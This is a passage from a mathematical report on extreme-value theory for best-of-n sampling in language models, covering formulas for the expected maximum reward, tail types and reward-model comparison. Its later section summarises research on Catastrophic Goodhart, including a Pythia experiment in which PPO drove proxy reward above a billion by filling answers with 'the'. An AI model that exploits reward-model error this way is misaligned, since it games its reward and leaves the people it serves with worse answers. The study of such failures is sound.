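The leading formula √(2 log n) is more than twice the true gain at n = 2. It is 33% too high at n = 16, 15% at n = 1,000 and 11% at n = 10,000. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares methods for computing these values in R, lists 6.447 for ten billion draws. The leading formula gives 6.786, which is still 5% too high.

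Theoretical papers on best-of-n sampling often give only the leading-order formula. For example, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) states that the expected maximum lies between √(2 log n) − o(1) and √(2 log n), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. At n = 512, the largest sample count in the paper's experiments, the o(1) term is 0.49, or 16% of the expected maximum. This doesn't affect the paper's comparison of the best possible choice with the choice a flawed reward model makes, because both gains are multiples of the same expected maximum, which cancels from their ratio. But estimating the reward gained from 512 answers requires a more accurate formula.

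### The two correction terms

The first term corrects the location of the top score. Let b be the score that one answer in n exceeds. For large b, the probability of exceeding b is close to φ(b)/b, where φ is the standard Gaussian density. Setting this equal to 1/n and taking logarithms gives

b²/2 + log b + (1/2)·log(2π) = log n.

Write L for √(2 log n). If we ignored the second and third terms on the left, b would be L. To include them, put b = L − δ with δ small. Then b²/2 is about log n − Lδ, and log b is about log L, so

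δ = (log L + (1/2)·log(2π))/L = (log log n + log 4π)/(2L).

The second term accounts for the difference between b and the mean of the top score, which in the Gumbel domain is about 0.577 times the scale of the fluctuations. Moving up from b by z/b multiplies the probability of exceeding the score by about e^(−z), so for Gaussian scores that scale is 1/b, or roughly 1/L. Together,

expected maximum ≈ L − (log log n + log 4π)/(2L) + 0.577/L.

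At n = 100, the first correction is −0.669 and the second is +0.190. The corrected estimate is 4.5% too high at n = 16, 1.9% at n = 100 and 0.9% at n = 1,000. It is of little use for very small n, where the error is 12% at n = 4 and 33% at n = 2.

A further term is available. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, study the rescaled maximum Y = L·(M_n − L + c/L), where c = (log log n + log 4π)/2. The formula above takes the mean of Y to be 0.577. They expand it as

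0.577 − c²/(4 log n) + 1.577·c/(2 log n),

with an error of order 1/log n. (The coefficient 1.577 comes from their proof; the statement of the lemma has 0.577 in its place.) At n = 100 these terms make matters worse. They put the mean of Y at 0.70, when its true value is 0.43, because the part they leave out is as large as the part they include. Carrying the same expansion through every term of order 1/log n gives

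mean of Y ≈ 0.577 − ((c − 1.577)² + 2.645)/(4 log n),

where 2.645 is 1 + π²/6. With this value in place of 0.577, the estimated gain at n = 100 is 2.505, less than 0.1% below the exact one, and at n = 1,000 the error is about 0.01%. The longer formula is 1.3% too low at n = 16, and at n = 2 it gives a negative gain. Like most expansions of this kind, it improves large n at the expense of small n.

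### Why √(2KL) works at small n

Subtracting (n − 1)/n from log n in the leading formula gives √(2KL). We can compare (n − 1)/n with the amount we would need to subtract to make the formula exact, which is log n minus half the square of the gain.

| n | Subtraction needed for an exact match | Subtraction in the KL formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.856 | 0.750 |
| 16 | 1.213 | 0.938 |
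| 100 | 1.461 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1.654 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 1.793 | 1.000 |

At n = 2, the subtraction from log n needed to match the exact gain is almost equal to the 1/2 subtracted in the KL formula. The leading formula subtracts nothing, and because log 2 is only 0.69, omitting that 1/2 causes nearly all of its error. As n grows, the needed subtraction keeps increasing, roughly as half of log log n, while the one in the KL formula levels off at 1. But log n is large by then, so at n = 10,000 a shortfall of 0.79 out of 9.2 leaves the gain only 5% below √(2KL).

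The ratio does not collapse at the lower end either. The density n·u^(n−1) of the winning rank makes sense for every real n above 0, so we can let n approach 1 continuously. Put n = 1 + ε with ε small:

1. The density of the winning rank becomes 1 + ε(1 + log u), up to terms of order ε².
2. The KL divergence becomes ε²/2, so √(2KL) is ε.
3. The gain becomes ε times the covariance between the score and the logarithm of its rank.

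For Gaussian scores this covariance is 0.903. Both the score and the logarithm of its rank have a standard deviation of 1, so 0.903 is also their correlation. It is the value of ρ in the small-shift formula ρσ√(2KL) for the direction in which best-of-n sampling begins to move the model. The ratio therefore starts at 0.903. It rises slowly toward 1 as n grows, reaching 0.908 at n = 2 and 0.971 at n = 10 billion.

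The gain is about 0.93·σ√(2KL), with an error of at most 2.5% at every n in the table.

The choice of horizontal axis also affects estimates of σ. Plotted against √(2 log n), a straight line through the exact gains at n = 16 and n = 1,000 has slope 1.08σ and intercept −0.78σ, so its slope overstates the spread of the scores by 8%. Plotted against √(2KL), the line through the same two gains has slope 0.97σ and intercept −0.09σ.

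### Slow convergence to the Gumbel law

The formulas so far concern the mean of the top score, but some methods rely on the Gumbel law for its whole distribution. Fisher and Tippett noted in 1928 that Gaussian maxima approach this law "with extreme slowness".

Hall (1979), in *On the rate of convergence of normal extremes*, made the remark precise. He proved that, with the best choice of centre and scale, the largest vertical gap between the distribution functions of the rescaled maximum and the Gumbel law shrinks in proportion to 1/log n. Squaring the number of answers therefore only halves the gap. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) gives Hall's upper bound as 3/log n, which exceeds 1 for n up to 20 and so gives no information there. At n = 100 the bound is 0.65, though the true gap is much smaller.

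The slow convergence comes mostly from approximating the Gaussian tail as exponential, and little of it comes from sampling. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) splits the approximation into steps. The first treats the number of draws above a high threshold as a Poisson variable, and its error is only of order log(n)/n. The later steps, which replace the tail, introduce larger errors. The Gaussian tail is nearly exponential over a short enough range, but the range over which the top score fluctuates shrinks only as 1/√(2 log n).

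The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of centre and scale. Hall used the solution b* of φ(b*)/b* = 1/n as the centre and 1/b* as the scale. Gasull and colleagues use the exact 1 − 1/n quantile b as the centre and b/(1 + b²) as the scale, and they prove that the gap is at most 1/log n for n ≥ 5. At n = 1,000, they compute a gap of 5.3 percentage points with Hall's constants and 1.5 points with their own. With Hall's constants, the gap falls to 1.5 points only at n = 10 billion.

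They also give an explicit formula for b that needs no table of the Gaussian distribution. With q = log(n²/(2π)), it is

b ≈ √(q − log q + (log(2 log n + 1/2) − 2)/q).

At n = 100 this gives 2.3263, which matches the true quantile to four decimals. The usual approximation, L − (log log n + log 4π)/(2L), gives 2.366.

Most work on language models uses the usual explicit centre, often with scale 1/L. For that choice, Ma and Tian prove that the largest gap is asymptotically (log log n)²/(16e·log n). This rate is slower than Hall's, and the formula is also inaccurate at ordinary n. It drops the constant log 4π, which is negligible compared with log log n in the limit, but log log n exceeds that constant only when n is above about 287,000. At n = 100, the formula gives a gap of 1.2 percentage points, while direct calculation gives 5.9.

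Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, compare this same approximation with what they call the empirical distribution of maximum rewards, and report a close fit from n = 32. They simulated that distribution by running 10,000 trials for each n, drawing n numbers from a Gaussian distribution in each trial. The comparison therefore tests the Gumbel approximation for Gaussian scores but provides no evidence on whether a reward model's scores are Gaussian, a question they take up separately. The fit improves only gradually with n, and 32 is not a special threshold. With their constants, the largest gap is 6.4 percentage points at n = 32, 5.9 at n = 100 and 4.0 at n = 10,000.

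They use the approximation to match best-of-n sampling with an exponentially tilted policy. For standard Gaussian scores, the matched policy's mean score equals the usual centre, without the 0.577/L term. At n = 100 this mean is 2.37, about 6% below the true gain of best-of-100.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) also settle on 32 in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Their rule stops sampling early when more answers are likely to do harm, but they do not let it act before the 32nd answer because they found that the extreme-value approximation is off by about 3–4% on average at that point. The corrected formula for the mean has a similar error; it is 3.2% too high at n = 32. An error of 3% is small enough for a rough stopping rule, but doubling n from 32 raises the gain by only 13%, and the error is about a quarter of that increase.

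### What each doubling adds

Near the top score, the Gaussian tail quantile function rises by about 1/√(2 log n) for each unit increase in log n, so each doubling of n should raise the gain by about 0.69/√(2 log n). This approximation is 3–5% too low for the doublings in this table from 16 answers upwards.

| Doubling of n | Rise in the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.564 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.394 |
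| 16 to 32 | 0.304 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.251 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 0.167 |

The gain per doubling falls slowly, dropping by only a third between the doubling from 16 to 32 answers and the one from 512 to 1,024. The gain per answer falls much faster, because each doubling requires twice as many new answers as the one before. The second answer adds 0.564 standard deviations, while the last 512 of 1,024 answers add an average of 0.0004 each.

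Going from one answer to two raises the expected maximum reward by 0.564 standard deviations. Achieving the same increase from 100 answers requires about 560 in total, and from 10,000 it requires about 115,000.

### Which formula to use

The numerical integral works for every n and takes a few lines of code, so it should be the default. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also recommends computing exact values once by numerical integration and storing them in a table. When a closed formula is more convenient, the best one depends on n.

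| Range of n | Formula for standard Gaussian scores | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 300 | 0.01586 + 0.86528ℓ − 0.11227ℓ² + 0.011532ℓ³ − 0.00053022ℓ⁴, with ℓ = log n | at most about 0.0013 |
| 10 to 50 | Blom: the (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25) quantile | about 0.5% or less |
| above 50 | Elfving: the (n − 0.393)/(n + 0.215) quantile | about 0.2% |
| above 100, without a quantile function | the corrected formula with the longer expression for the mean of Y | below 0.1% |
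| 2 to 10,000, by hand | 0.93·√(2KL) | at most 2.5% |

The polynomial, from the same page, is a fit to exact values from n = 2 to 300. It has no theoretical basis, and above n = 800 it is too high by about 0.01. Elfving's 1947 formula uses π/8 where Blom's 1958 formula uses 0.375, and according to the page it is more accurate than Blom's from n = 48.

For n above 2,000, the page's code switches to a formula by Chen and Tyler, the 0.5264^(1/n) quantile. Elfving's formula is more accurate in this range. At n = 10,000 it is 0.2% too low, while Chen and Tyler's is 0.6% too low. As n grows, the expected maximum approaches the score that a single answer exceeds with probability e^(−0.577)/n, or 0.561/n, where 0.577 is the mean of the Gumbel distribution. Elfving's formula uses about 0.607/n and Chen and Tyler's about 0.642/n. Both probabilities are too large, so both estimates are slightly low,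 but Elfving's is closer.

In practice, estimating σ usually introduces a larger error than 0.93·√(2KL) does at any n in its range. When the scores are Gaussian, an estimate of σ from 100 answers to a prompt is typically off by 7%, and so is the predicted gain. The error of √(2 log n) at n = 100 is three times as large.

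## Exponential, stretched-exponential and log-normal scores

Exponential scores gain about one unit for each nat of KL. The maximum grows faster for heavier tails, like (log n)^(1/p) for a tail of exp(−x^p) and like exp(σ√(2 log n)) for log-normal scores. All of these distributions share the Gumbel limit law with the Gaussian, whose maximum grows only like √(log n). A strictly increasing rescaling of the scores can turn any of these growth laws into another without changing which answers are selected.

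The table gives the gain for four distributions, each in units of its own standard deviation.

| n | KL | Gaussian | Exponential | Tail exp(−√x) | Log-normal, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.94 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 8.79 | 21.3 | 22.2 |

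### Exponential scores

For exponential scores with mean 1, the expected maximum is exactly the harmonic number H_n. The gain is therefore 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, and the nth answer adds exactly 1/n to it. Since KL is log n − (n − 1)/n,

gain = KL + (H_n − log n − 1/n).

The bracketed term is 0.31 at n = 2 and 0.55 at n = 16, and it rises toward 0.577. At n = 100, the expected maximum is 5.19, the gain is 4.19 and the KL divergence is 3.62 nats. At large n, each doubling of n adds about 0.69 to the gain, whereas for Gaussian scores each doubling adds less than the one before.

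For exponential scores, the sub-gamma ceiling is √(2KL) + KL. The exact limit is lower and easy to find, because the best policy at a given KL is again the exponentially tilted one:

1. Tilting multiplies the density e^(−x) by e^(tx) and rescales it, which gives another exponential distribution with a larger mean m.
2. The gain is g = m − 1.
3. The KL divergence between the two exponentials is m − 1 − log m.

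The largest possible gain g therefore satisfies g − log(1 + g) = KL. At a KL of 3.62 nats, g is 5.48, so best-of-100 reaches 76% of the limit, compared with 93% for Gaussian scores. The ratio for exponential scores tends to 1 as n grows, but is only 86% at n = 1,000,000.

The tilted policy has a higher mean than best-of-100 because a minority of its scores are very high. Its median score is lower, at 4.50 compared with 4.98. A user who receives one answer will more often get a high score from best-of-100.

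### Tails of the form exp(−x^p)

Suppose a score exceeds x with probability exp(−x^p) for x ≥ 0. Setting this probability equal to e^(−t) gives h(t) = t^(1/p), so on average one answer in n scores above (log n)^(1/p). The expected maximum grows at the same rate. Because log n and KL differ by less than one nat, the gain grows like KL^(1/p).

Squaring the number of answers n multiplies the 1 − 1/n quantile by 2^(1/p), where p is the exponent. This factor is 1.41 for p = 2, 2 for p = 1 (the exponential) and 4 for p = 1/2. A Gaussian score with standard deviation σ corresponds to p = 2, since its tail is exp(−x²/(2σ²)) times a factor that varies much more slowly. Distributions with p below 1 are called stretched exponentials.

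With p = 1/2, a score is the square of a standard exponential variable, so the top score is the square of the largest of n exponentials. The mean of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, and hence

expected maximum = H_n² + (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

At n = 100 this is 26.91 + 1.63 = 28.54. A single answer has a mean score of 2, so the gain is 26.54. The leading formula KL² gives only 13.07, about half as much. For large n, the gain in terms of KL is approximately

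KL² + 3.15·KL + 2.13,

and the linear term is larger than the square until n reaches about 63.

Lower-order terms like these distort any estimate of p from a measured curve. An analyst might, for example, fit gain ∝ KL^c through the exact gains at n = 16 and n = 1,000.

| Score distribution | Fitted exponent c | Exponent in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Exponential | 0.86 | 1 |
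| Tail exp(−√x) | 1.39 | 2 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 1.36 | none, since growth exceeds every power of KL |

The fit is close for Gaussian scores but fails for heavier tails. It also gives nearly the same exponent for two distributions whose growth laws have different forms.

Most familiar distributions have an extra power of x in front of the exponential. Gasull, López-Salcedo and Utzet (2013), in *Maxima of Weibull-like distributions and the Lambert W function*, study tails of the form K·x^m·exp(−C·x^p), which include the gamma distribution. The maximum grows like ((log n)/C)^(1/p) whatever K and m are, but these constants can matter a great deal at finite n. For the tail e·x·e^(−x) with x ≥ 1, the 1 − 1/n quantile at n = 100 is 7.64, while log n is 4.61. The usual correction, log n + log log n + 1, gives 7.13. Adding one more term reduces the error to within 0.002, and without that term the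 error is still 0.25 at n = 1,000,000. Gasull et al. needed this accuracy for satellite navigation receivers, which look for the strongest of up to a million power measurements.

### Log-normal scores

A log-normal score is e^(σZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. Exponentiation preserves order, so the top score is e^(σM), where M is the highest of n standard Gaussians. Since M is close to √(2 log n) for large n, the expected maximum grows like

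exp(σ√(2 log n)).

Log-normal growth is faster than every power of log n, because (log n)^c = exp(c·log log n) and σ√(2 log n) eventually exceeds c·log log n for any c. It is slower than every positive power of n, because n^ε = exp(ε·log n) and ε·log n eventually exceeds σ√(2 log n) for any ε > 0.

The formula is accurate only for very large n, because an error in the estimate of M enters through the exponent. With σ = 1 and n = 100, it gives 20.8, while the exact expected maximum is 13.6. This is a 53% error, compared with 21% for √(2 log n) with Gaussian scores at the same n. At n = 1,000,000, the formula gives 192, while one answer in a million scores above 116.

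Chen (2025), in *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long-Range Dependence*, places the log-normal in a larger family with tails exp(−(log x)^γ) for γ above 1, where the log-normal corresponds to γ = 2. The 1 − 1/n quantile in this family is exp((log n)^(1/γ)). Chen also describes tails that are lighter than these but heavier than every stretched exponential, such as exp(−exp((log x)^γ)) with γ between 0 and 1. The quantile for this example is exp((log log n)^(1/γ)), which also outgrows every power of log n.

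### The von Mises condition and the scale of fluctuations

Let a(x) be the probability that a score exceeds x, divided by the density at x. This is the reciprocal of the hazard rate. A distribution satisfies the von Mises condition if the derivative of a(x) tends to zero as x approaches the upper end of the distribution, which may be infinite. Every such distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain. Johnson notes that a distribution is in the domain exactly when its tail equals the tail of a distribution that satisfies the condition, multiplied by a factor that converges to a positive constant.

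Suppose x rises by z·a(x). If the derivative of a is nearly zero there, a(x) changes by only a tiny fraction of itself over this distance, and the hazard rate stays almost constant. An exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, so the tail here is close to exponential, and the tail probability is multiplied by about e^(−z). The maximum therefore approximately follows a Gumbel distribution centred at b_n, the 1 − 1/n quantile, with scale a(b_n). This scale is also the slope of h at log n, so the quantile rises by about a(b_n) for each unit increase in log n.

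| Score distribution | a(x), for large x | Scale of fluctuations, for large n | Scale as a share of b_n at n = 100 | Share at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1/x | 1/√(2 log n) | 16% | 4% |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 22% | 7% |
| Tail exp(−√x) | 2√x | 2·log n | 43% | 14% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | x/log x | b_n/√(2 log n) | 38% | 20% |

For tails of the form exp(−x^p), a(x) is x^(1−p)/p, and its derivative is a multiple of x^(−p), which tends to zero for every positive p. The maximum fluctuates on a scale of (log n)^(1/p − 1)/p, which shrinks with n when p is above 1, stays constant when p = 1 and grows when p is below 1. For log-normal scores, the derivative of a(x) falls only like 1/log x, but it still tends to zero. A power-law tail x^(−α) has a(x) = x/α, whose derivative is the constant 1/α, so it lies outside the Gumbel domain of attraction.

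The last two columns also measure growth on a logarithmic scale. The maximum of log-normal scores with σ = 1 grows locally like n^0.38 at n = 100 and like n^0.20 at n = 1,000,000. Over a short range of n, such a curve is hard to distinguish from a power law.

How quickly the Gumbel law becomes accurate also depends on p. For exactly exponential scores, the largest gap between the distribution of the rescaled maximum and the Gumbel law is about 0.27/n, or 0.3 percentage points at n = 100. According to *On accompanying measures and asymptotic expansions in limit theorems* (2020), within a broad class of tails similar to exp(−x^p), convergence can be faster than logarithmic only when p = 1.

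### Heavy tails inside the Gumbel domain

A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. Stretched exponentials with p below 1 and log-normal scores are therefore heavy-tailed, and their moment generating functions are infinite for every positive t. Yet both satisfy the von Mises condition for the Gumbel domain, so a statistical test that places a reward model's scores in that domain does not rule out heavy tails.

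Chen shows that log-normal-type tails have a stronger property, called subexponentiality. For a high level x, the probability that the sum of two independent scores exceeds x is about twice the probability that a single score does. When the sum exceeds x, it is usually because one of the scores is very large, as with power-law tails.

This difference matters for gold reward. *Whether or Where?* considers scores that equal a bounded gold reward plus an independent error. Suppose the selected answer has a very high score s. If its gold reward is r, its error must be s − r. If its gold reward is 0, the error must be s. The ratio of the error densities at s − r and s shows how strongly the high score favours the better answer:

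- With Gaussian errors, the ratio grows without limit as s increases, and the expected gold reward of the selected answer approaches the highest possible value.
- With Laplace errors, which have an exponential tail of scale b, the ratio settles at e^(r/b). Gold reward rises to a plateau below the maximum.
- With log-normal or stretched-exponential errors, the ratio tends to 1. A very high score carries almost no information about gold reward, which returns to the average for a single answer.

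Power-law errors behave the same way as log-normal ones. In this model, the behavior of gold reward changes at the exponential tail, which lies well inside the Gumbel domain.

### Rescaling the scores

If g is a strictly increasing function, replacing each score S with g(S) replaces h(t) with g(h(t)). Best-of-n sampling still picks the same answer from every batch, so the KL divergence stays the same, but the growth law can change completely. The table shows exponential scores E on four scales.

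| Reported score | Limit law | 1 − 1/n quantile | At n = 100 | At n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log E | Gumbel | log log n | 1.53 | 2.22 |
| E | Gumbel | log n | 4.61 | 9.21 |
| e^(E/3) | Fréchet | n^(1/3) | 4.64 | 21.5 |
| 1 − e^(−E) | reversed Weibull | 1 − 1/n | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

The four rows describe the same reward model and selected answers, but all three limit laws appear. Reporting e^E instead of e^(E/3) would make the expected maximum infinite for every n. Taking logarithms turns log-normal scores into Gaussian ones and power-law scores into exponential ones. Only a rescaling of the form cS + d, with c positive, preserves the growth law in every case, and it multiplies the gain by c. Dividing scores by their standard deviation therefore removes differences in units but not differences in curvature.

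Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse a regression model that draws k answers and keeps the one its judge scores highest. When the judge measures true squared error, the selected answer's expected squared error falls like 1/k², and its distance from the target falls like 1/k.

Rescaling also affects what a heavy tail implies about gold reward. Suppose S is gold reward plus Gaussian error, and a developer reports e^S. The reported scores have a log-normal-type tail, but e^S and S rank responses in the same order, so best-of-n selects the same response with either and gold reward keeps improving. The classification in *Whether or Where?* applies on the scale where the error is additive and independent of gold reward, and the reported scores alone are not enough to identify that scale.

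Adaptive methods, which decide after each answer whether to draw another, depend on the scale of the rewards. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, stop when the expected improvement from one more answer no longer justifies the extra compute. They found that reward scales vary greatly between prompts, so they convert each reward into an acceptance rate between 0 and 1, relative to an estimate of that prompt's 99th percentile. To estimate the percentile, they exponentiate the rewards, fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median, and convert back by taking logarithms. Their method matched ordinary best-of-n sampling with 15–35% fewer answers.

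The fitted curve grows only like log log n on the original scale. For standard Gaussian scores, fitting the upper half this way would put the 1 − 1/n quantile at 2.07 instead of 2.33 for n = 100, and at 3.19 instead of 4.75 for n = 1,000,000. The fit is usable near the 99th percentile but would be inaccurate for much larger n.

### Comparing reward models

If one reward model's top score rises linearly with KL and another's rises with the square root of KL, that is no evidence that the first model selects better answers. The second model's scores could be the square roots of the first's, in which case both would select the same answers. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports upper tails close to Gaussian for the reward distributions it collected, but exponentiating those rewards would have made the tails log-normal.

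Mroueh suggests using a reference policy with heavier-tailed rewards as one way past the square-root ceiling. This is reasonable if the reward model is fixed, because a heavier upper tail then means that the policy produces more answers with very high scores. If the heavier tail comes from changing the reward model, it may reflect only a change of scale.

Changing the score scale can reverse which of two policies has the higher mean. At a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, the tilted policy for exponential scores has a mean score of 6.48, and best-of-100 has 5.19. If each score E is replaced by its rank, 1 − e^(−E), the means become 0.87 and 0.99. The tilted policy maximizes the mean of E at this divergence, but it returns low-ranked answers much more often than best-of-100.

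Ranks alone do not help compare reward models either. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) proves that the selected answer outscores a fresh answer from the reference policy with probability n/(n + 1). At n = 100, this probability is 99% for every reward model without ties, including one that assigns scores at random.

Raw scores have a meaning when a reward model is well calibrated. Many developers train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one answer to another are e^d to 1, where d is the first answer's score minus the second's. A difference of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a 73% preference, which can be checked against human choices. An answer scoring 4.19 above the mean would be preferred to an answer with the mean score at odds of 66 to 1. Checks on ordinary pairs of answers provide little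 evidence about such large differences, because few of those pairs contain an answer as extreme as the best of 100.

A fairer way to compare the two reward models is to have both score the same n answers, then have the same human raters or gold reward model judge the two selected answers. If neither reward model produces ties, equal n also means equal KL, so any difference in measured quality comes from which answer each model ranks highest.

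## Power-law scores

If a score exceeds x with probability x^(−α), the expected maximum grows like n^(1/α), which is exponential in KL divergence at rate 1/α. Doubling the expected maximum takes about 2^α times as many answers, or 8 times as many when α = 3. With power-law tails, other policies can reach an arbitrarily high mean score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Most tests of reward models have found lighter tails, but a test on tens of thousands of scores could miss a rare power-law component.

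### The expected maximum

Take scores with the tail x^(−α) for x ≥ 1, known as the Pareto distribution. The tail quantile function is e^(t/α), so the top score is e^(T/α), where T is the largest of n standard exponentials. In the picture of n timers, T is the sum of n independent waits, and the wait while k timers are still running is exponential with mean 1/k. The top score is therefore a product of n independent factors, one for each wait W:

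1. For any s below k, the mean of e^(sW) is the integral of e^(sw)·k·e^(−kw) over positive w, which equals k/(k − s).
2. Here s = 1/α, and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means.
3. The expected maximum is therefore the product of k/(k − 1/α) over k = 1, 2, …, n.

The gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, turns this product into an exact formula:

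expected maximum = Γ(n + 1)·Γ(1 − 1/α)/Γ(n + 1 − 1/α).

For large n, the ratio Γ(n + 1)/Γ(n + 1 − 1/α) is close to n^(1/α), and so

expected maximum ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α).

With α = 3 and n = 1,000, the expected maximum score is about n^(1/3) × Γ(2/3) = 10 × 1.354, or 13.5. The mean score of a single answer is α/(α − 1), or 1.5.

| α | Mean score | Expected maximum at n = 100 | at n = 1,000 | at n = 10,000 |
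|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 57.8 | 268 | 1,243 |
| 2 | 2 | 17.7 | 56.1 | 177 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.29 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 2.93 | 4.64 | 7.35 |

The large-n formula is far more accurate here than √(2 log n) is for Gaussian scores. With α = 3, it is 5% too low at n = 2 and 0.7% too low at n = 16, and the relative error is about 1/(9n) for larger n.

Since log n = KL + 1 − 1/n, the growth in KL is

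expected maximum ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α)·e^(1/α)·e^(KL/α).

For α = 3 this is 1.89·e^(KL/3), so each further nat multiplies the expected maximum by 1.40.

Real distributions follow a power law only approximately, and only for high scores. If the tail is close to c·x^(−α), the same formula applies with cn in place of n, but it is accurate only once n is large enough for the top score to fall where the power law holds. For example, Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has α = 3 and c ≈ 1.10, which raises the estimate at n = 1,000 from 13.5 to 14.0.

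### Infinite means and unstable averages

The factor for k = 1 is 1/(1 − 1/α), and it comes from the wait W for the last timer. When α is 1 or less, the mean of e^(W/α) is infinite, because e^(w/α) grows at least as fast as the exponential density e^(−w) falls. This wait is present for every n, so the expected maximum is always infinite, even for n = 1. The median top score is still finite. It is about (n/log 2)^(1/α), or about 1,443 for α = 1 and n = 1,000.

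Squaring the top score replaces 1/α with 2/α in every factor, so the mean square and the variance are both infinite when α is 2 or less. Drawing more answers per run does not make them finite, because the top score exceeds a very high level x with probability close to n·x^(−α), which has the same exponent as the probability for a single score.

With α = 1.5 and n = 1,000, the expected maximum is 268 and the median maximum is about 128. One run in a thousand has a maximum above 10,000. A single such run among 100 raises their average maximum by at least 97, more than a third of the expected value. Averages converge when α is between 1 and 2, but slowly. Their typical error over r runs shrinks like r^(−(1 − 1/α)), so halving it takes 8 times as many runs when α = 1.5, compared with 4 times as many when the variance is finite. Reporting the median maximum avoids this problem.

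### High mean scores at small KL

Best-of-n sampling is only one way to use a heavy tail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what a policy could achieve if it could choose how often to give extreme answers. Its Theorem 1 shows that if the reference distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the reference below ε. This covers log-normal scores and power laws with α above 1.

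The proof constructs such a distribution. It shifts the scores so that the reference mean is 0, takes a constant c above M, and defines q as the probability that a reference score exceeds a high threshold t.

1. Raise the probability of scoring above t from q to c/t, and lower the probability of scoring below t to 1 − c/t. Leave relative probabilities within each part unchanged.
2. This moves a probability of c/t − q from scores averaging below 0 to scores averaging above t. The new mean is therefore at least c − tq, and tq tends to 0 because the reference mean is finite.
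3. The part of the KL divergence from scores below t tends to 0, since both the old and the new probability of that part tend to 1.
4. The part from scores above t is (c/t)·log((c/t)/q), which is at most (c/t)·log(1/q).
5. Because a heavy tail falls more slowly than every exponential, log(1/q) is eventually below at for every a > 0. The bound in step 4 is then below ac, and since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence tends to 0.

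Step 5 fails for exponential and lighter tails, where log(1/q) grows at least in proportion to t. For sub-Gaussian scores, the ceiling σ√(2KL) rules out such a policy.

A language model generates an answer token by token, so the paper also has to show that a policy can produce this distribution. Theorem 3 does this by multiplying the probability of each complete answer by a factor that depends only on its score, then setting each next-token probability to its conditional probability under the new distribution.

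The table applies the construction to Pareto scores with α = 3. Each policy has the same gain as best-of-1,000, which is 12.0.

| Policy | Share of answers scoring above t | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | – | 5.91 |
| Construction with t = 100 | 8.1% | 0.84 |
| Construction with t = 1,000 | 0.80% | 0.12 |
| Construction with t = 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.00023 |

Best-of-n sampling cannot make this trade because choosing n fixes both its KL divergence and its expected score. With n = 2, the KL divergence is already 0.19 nats, but the mean rises only from 1.5 to 1.8. Best-of-n also never makes an answer more than n times as likely as before, since the density of the winning rank is at most n. The construction with t = 1,000 makes answers above the threshold about 8 million times as likely, but still returns them so rarely that the average log ratio stays small.

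Other divergences penalise this more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. It is 6.2 nats for best-of-1,000 and 11.1 nats for the construction with t = 1,000, which reverses the ranking of the two policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* recommends Rényi penalties in reinforcement learning for this reason. Its guarantees assume tails of the form exp(−x^θ), which are lighter than power laws. Power laws with α above 2 have finite variance, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still bounds the gain at a fixed order-2 divergence.

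The theorem depends on the scale of the scores. After a logarithmic transformation, best-of-1,000 gains 2.16, while the policy with t = 1,000 gains only 0.06. Kwa and colleagues note that such a transformation can prevent the problem, but can also do harm if large rewards are real. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

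They prove that if gold reward is light-tailed and reward-model error makes the proxy heavy-tailed, mean proxy reward can go to infinity as KL goes to zero, while mean gold reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. An experiment tested this by training the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia 1B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The proxy reward included a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared, and the KL penalty was adjusted towards a target of 0.5. Proxy reward rose above one billion and the answers filled up with "the". According to the paper, the result depends on training settings, and clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

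They also simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 draws, using scores equal to gold reward plus independent error. With log-normal or Student-t errors, gold reward rose at first, then began to fall at around n = 100 or n = 1,000 in five of six cases. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 1/2, gold reward never rose noticeably.

### The Hill estimator and the 2024 tests

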